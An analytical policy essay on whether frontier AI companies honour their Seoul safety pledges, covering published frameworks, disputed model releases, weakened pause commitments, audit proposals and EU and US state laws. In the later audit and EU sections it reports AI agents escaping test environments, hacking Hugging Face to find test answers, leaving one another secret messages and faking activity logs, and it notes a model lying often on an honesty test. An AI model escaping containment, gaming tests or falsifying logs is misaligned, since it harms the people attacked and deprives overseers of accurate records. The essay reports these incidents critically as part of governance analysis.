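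The ten include Meta, whose published framework the Midas Project considered incomplete, so the grades reflect the group's judgement of quality as well as whether a document existed. METR's count is simpler. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists frameworks from twelve companies, all among the twenty that had signed by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, accounts for the other eight.

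METR also recorded which elements each framework contains. Three relate closely to the Seoul text: thresholds based on a model's capabilities, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Only six frameworks had all three.

| What the signer had published | Signers |
|---|---|
| A framework with all three elements | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| A framework without at least one of them | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
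| A narrower document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

A company in the second row has not necessarily broken its promise on thresholds, because the Seoul text lets signers base them on things other than capabilities, such as estimates of risk. A framework with no conditions for halting development, such as Amazon's or xAI's, is harder to reconcile with a pledge "not to develop or deploy". The companies in the last row missed the deadline. Two of them, Zhipu and Mistral, still had not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

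None of the three Chinese signers, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, appears among the companies with a framework. In December 2024, Z.ai signed a separate set of Chinese industry commitments, published by a research institute under China's industry ministry. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign at Seoul, signed them too. According to the Future of Life Institute, these commitments ask companies to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up teams to assess risk, define risk baselines and assess how people might abuse frontier systems.

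The Chinese commitments partly overlap with the Seoul commitments, but signing them does not fulfil the Seoul promise to publish a framework. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed them as "generic". The institute cautions against judging Chinese companies by American and European habits of voluntary publication, since Chinese companies work within a different system of binding rules and official guidance. A Chinese company may tell officials things it does not tell the public. That is a fair reason not to infer too much about Z.ai's internal safety work, but Z.ai promised at Seoul to publish a framework.

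### Disputes over particular models

A published framework is useful only if the company follows it when it has a model to sell. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and concluded that vague wording often makes this hard to judge. Disputes over individual releases show more clearly what outsiders can establish.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, calling the release experimental. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. The commitments gave the British government no power to make Google publish sooner.

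The Seoul text sets no deadline for a model card, so the delay alone does not prove a breach. The complaint is stronger under the White House pledge, in which companies promised a report with each significant new model. Google could argue that an experimental version did not count as a full release. That distinction made little difference to the public, who could use the model for three weeks before they could read even a short account of its risks.

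A similar argument followed Google's update of its "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, describes the case. The updated system scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied, then added that Google had carried out further safety checks. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

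In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" threshold for hacking ability under its own safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called this interpretation wrong but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the original wording was clear, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release.

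The case against xAI is stronger because it set a numerical threshold. xAI published an early draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller one that August, six months after the Seoul deadline. The August version barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger in models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models often do.

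xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. The company may have made the model more honest, or it may have tuned the model to pass that particular test. The score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even so, outsiders could compare a published result with a published limit, which they cannot do with most of the other companies' thresholds. Companies that write vaguer frameworks are harder to catch, so the number of breaches that watchdogs find is a poor guide to which companies are most careful.

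### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's broader July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts reviewed public documents and survey responses from five of the companies. Each expert graded the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C in the results table, although the text gives OpenAI a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

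These grades measure safety practice, so a company can get a bad one without breaking a promise. DeepSeek, for instance, failed but never signed the Seoul commitments. Only one of the 37 indicators directly measures compliance with those commitments.

The institute says that it cannot independently verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. For example, its index describes Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", with most of its policies and safeguards in operation, but this finding relies on Anthropic's own answer to the survey.

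Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Other experts might have given different grades, particularly for "existential safety", every company's worst area.

Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral can reasonably object to being graded on controls that its customers are supposed to add. But this does not explain why it has no safety framework, since the Seoul promise to publish one made no exception for open models. Meta has released open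 models too, and its framework covers them.

### Weaker promises to pause

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. They are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained all three elements in METR's count.

Anthropic made the clearest change. Its original policy committed it to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy lets Anthropic consider how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' when deciding whether to proceed. If that comparison plays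 a major role, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps choose the board must both approve the decision. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, so anyone monitoring the policy has to keep checking it. One monitor, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to risks that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, show that the change does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developers'. Google argued in an earlier framework that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them, and said that its own adoption might depend on what others did. One of the institute's reviewers judged that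 Google has since effectively voided its pause commitments. Meta promised outright in an earlier framework that "we will stop development" if a model posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. The same reviewer found that Meta had also retreated from its pause commitments.

The companies already had rivals when they signed at Seoul, and the pause pledge contained no exception for competition. The argument about competitors still has some force, because if a careful company stops, a careless one may still build the dangerous model, and the careful company will have less influence over what happens next. But if every company waits for the others to stop, none will. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that this support depends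 on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that each can verify.

Whether these revisions break the Seoul pledge is debatable. Signers may change their approach if they explain why, but they also promised to stop whenever they cannot keep the risk below their threshold. A framework that lets a company continue because its rivals have done so is hard to reconcile with that promise. Outsiders would struggle to detect an actual breach, because the duty to stop begins only when the company itself concludes that a model is too dangerous.

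Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a commercially ruinous slowdown. He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. To check whether he is right, an outsider would need to see the test results and discussions behind those judgements, most of which only Anthropic holds.

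## What audits and laws can add

An outsider with those test results would still need a precise promise to compare them with. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, looked for such promises in the twelve published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

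The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since those older industries have had decades to work out their methods. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by copying what its competitors had already put in writing. The gap was widest on governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best practices added up to 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

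SaferAI gave companies fewer points for writing "we may consider" than for "we will". Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, and many did not make clear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. SaferAI's researchers concede that this discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. But it prevents outsiders from predicting what a company will do, or showing afterwards that it should have acted differently.

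The scores don't show whether a threshold is sensible and, like the scores for the White House pledges, they are based on what companies wrote rather than what they did. For example, SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also counted things like safety research, put Google DeepMind far ahead. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to the May 2025 policy, and the February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause.

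### A promise to stop at "severe" risk

Suppose a company promises to stop developing a model if it poses a "severe" risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. The company tests a new model, decides that the risk is not severe and releases it.

A member of the public can read a company's pledge and model card. If the card reports that the model gave beginners a lot of help with laboratory work, the reader may well think the risk is severe. The company can disagree, and nothing it has published will show who is right. The reader also can't tell whether the company left a worse result out of the card.

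An auditor with access to the company could compare the model card with the raw results, check that the company tested the version it released, and ask the staff who ran the tests whether managers overruled them. If staff called the risk severe in an internal memo and the company went ahead anyway, she could report that it broke its promise. But if everyone at the company called the risk "serious but manageable", she could report only that she would have classified it differently.

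A regulator with legal powers could require the company to hand over the memo and could seek a fine. But to prove that the company broke its framework, the regulator would have to show what "severe" means, a word the company chose but didn't define.

Now suppose the company had promised to stop if beginners using the model completed twice as many steps of a harmless practice task as beginners using only a search engine. A reader could compare the published result with the limit, an auditor could confirm the result, and a regulator could prove a breach. The limit might still be too high, or the task a poor stand-in for weapon-making, but people could agree on whether the company had crossed the limit.

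### What auditors would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for giving outsiders this kind of access. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would see model internals, training processes, and records of the company's decisions and how it allocates computing power, and they would interview staff. They would also examine models that the company uses only internally.

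The proposal defines four "assurance levels" by how much an audit relies on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier developers. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, so a determined company might fool a level 2 auditor.

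Brundage and colleagues attach several conditions:

- Auditors disclose their financial ties to the company, and standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People moving between audit firms and AI companies wait for a set period first.
- Auditors choose their own methods, and the company may correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.
- A finding lapses when the model or the company changes enough to undermine it.
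- The public gets at least a summary, while the board and in some cases a regulator get the full report.

They also want a body to supervise the auditors, similar to the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

The waiting period may be hard to apply because the pool of experts is small. Among the people who worked on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report about California's AI law, one author has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

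### Auditors whom the company hires

Under the reported terms of the 2026 White House accord, each company picks its own auditor, so the promised auditors would meet few of these conditions. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and there is good evidence from another industry that payment matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less. Judging an AI model involves more interpretation than measuring pollution, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a client would probably have more room to do so.

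A company can also restrict what an auditor looks at. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. They found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which reflected badly on OpenAI. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

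California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate OpenAI without its permission. He served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, after disclosing only 27 to the public. This is one side's account, and the METR and Redwood researchers were studying a single episode. But if the figures are right, a legal investigation revealed dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

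### The European code

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose the largest risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among those that signed in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

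Companies that sign the EU's AI code of practice must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. This is stricter than the Seoul pledge, which let companies decide whether their own frameworks were good enough. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that companies' practices still fell below the code's standard, citing a lack of independent oversight and measurable thresholds. Companies send the framework to officials and must publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral had published no framework by June 2026, but it may have sent one to the AI Office.

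Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate suspected breaches and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly turnover. The first test of these powers is the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

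It may not have the power to go further. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act exempts research, that both incidents happened during tests, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the law will be narrower than the voluntary pledge in one important way, because the companies' promises at Seoul covered developing dangerous models as well as releasing them.

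### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the voluntary commitments law, in the words of the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, its sponsor. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists further duties:

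- The company publishes a report on each new frontier model.
- It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment every three months of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.
- It does not lie about catastrophic risks, how it manages them or whether it follows its framework.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

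SB 53 doesn't require audits. An earlier draft did, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. So far the checking looks limited. At a hearing in August 2026, a state official said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

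The Midas Project made the first public complaint under SB 53, about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

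Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case will test whether a state can punish a company for misleading people about safety without using a law written for AI. If Bonta wins, voluntary pledges may carry more legal risk than the companies expected when they signed them.

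New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have followed California with laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

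Companies would prefer not to answer to several authorities. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the US government's testing centre. This would have spared developers duplicate paperwork but left the public worse off, because the European code does not guarantee that Californians can read a developer's full framework, and an agreement to let a government centre test models does not show that the models passed.

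### How much a breach could cost

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the same company would have to commit 600 violations to face an equal penalty. SaferAI's researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, so ignoring one safeguard for a month might count as one violation or thirty. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, so a watchdog that finds a breach has to persuade that office to act.

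The fines in Bonta's lawsuit are smaller still, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. But he also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Such an order could cost a company far more than a fine under SB 53, especially if it delayed a model.

### Do fines reward vague promises?

The worry that fines will lead companies to promise less applies directly to SB 53. The law punishes a company for breaking a framework that the company wrote, and it sets no standard for these frameworks, as the Assembly committee pointed out in its analysis.

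Companies show some signs of responding in this way. OpenAI's defense that its framework was ambiguous is more useful when it could be fined. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". SaferAI's researchers scored Anthropic's older voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If the law applies only to the compliance document, Anthropic could break a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy without risking a fine.

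Still, fines cannot explain most of the vagueness, because companies were writing vague frameworks before SB 53 existed. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set thresholds for specific capabilities. In July the company released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final version of the framework without them. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September. xAI may have expected regulation, but it faced no fine under SB 53 for keeping the thresholds.

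Vague wording also gives a company less protection against the ban on lying. In the "severe" risk example, if the company told the public that its tests had found nothing alarming when its staff had found the opposite, it could be fined under SB 53 whatever "severe" means. But the attorney general would need the internal results to prove the lie, and SB 53 does not assign an auditor to look for them.

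The better answer to the objection is to regulate what a framework must contain. The European code does this, so a company that sends the AI Office an empty framework falls short of it, but the public can't easily check the AI Office's judgement. In California anyone can read the frameworks, but the law sets no standard for how precise they must be. A legislature could require a public framework with measurable thresholds and let a regulator reject any framework without them. Companies could still set their thresholds too high, but the public would be able to see them.
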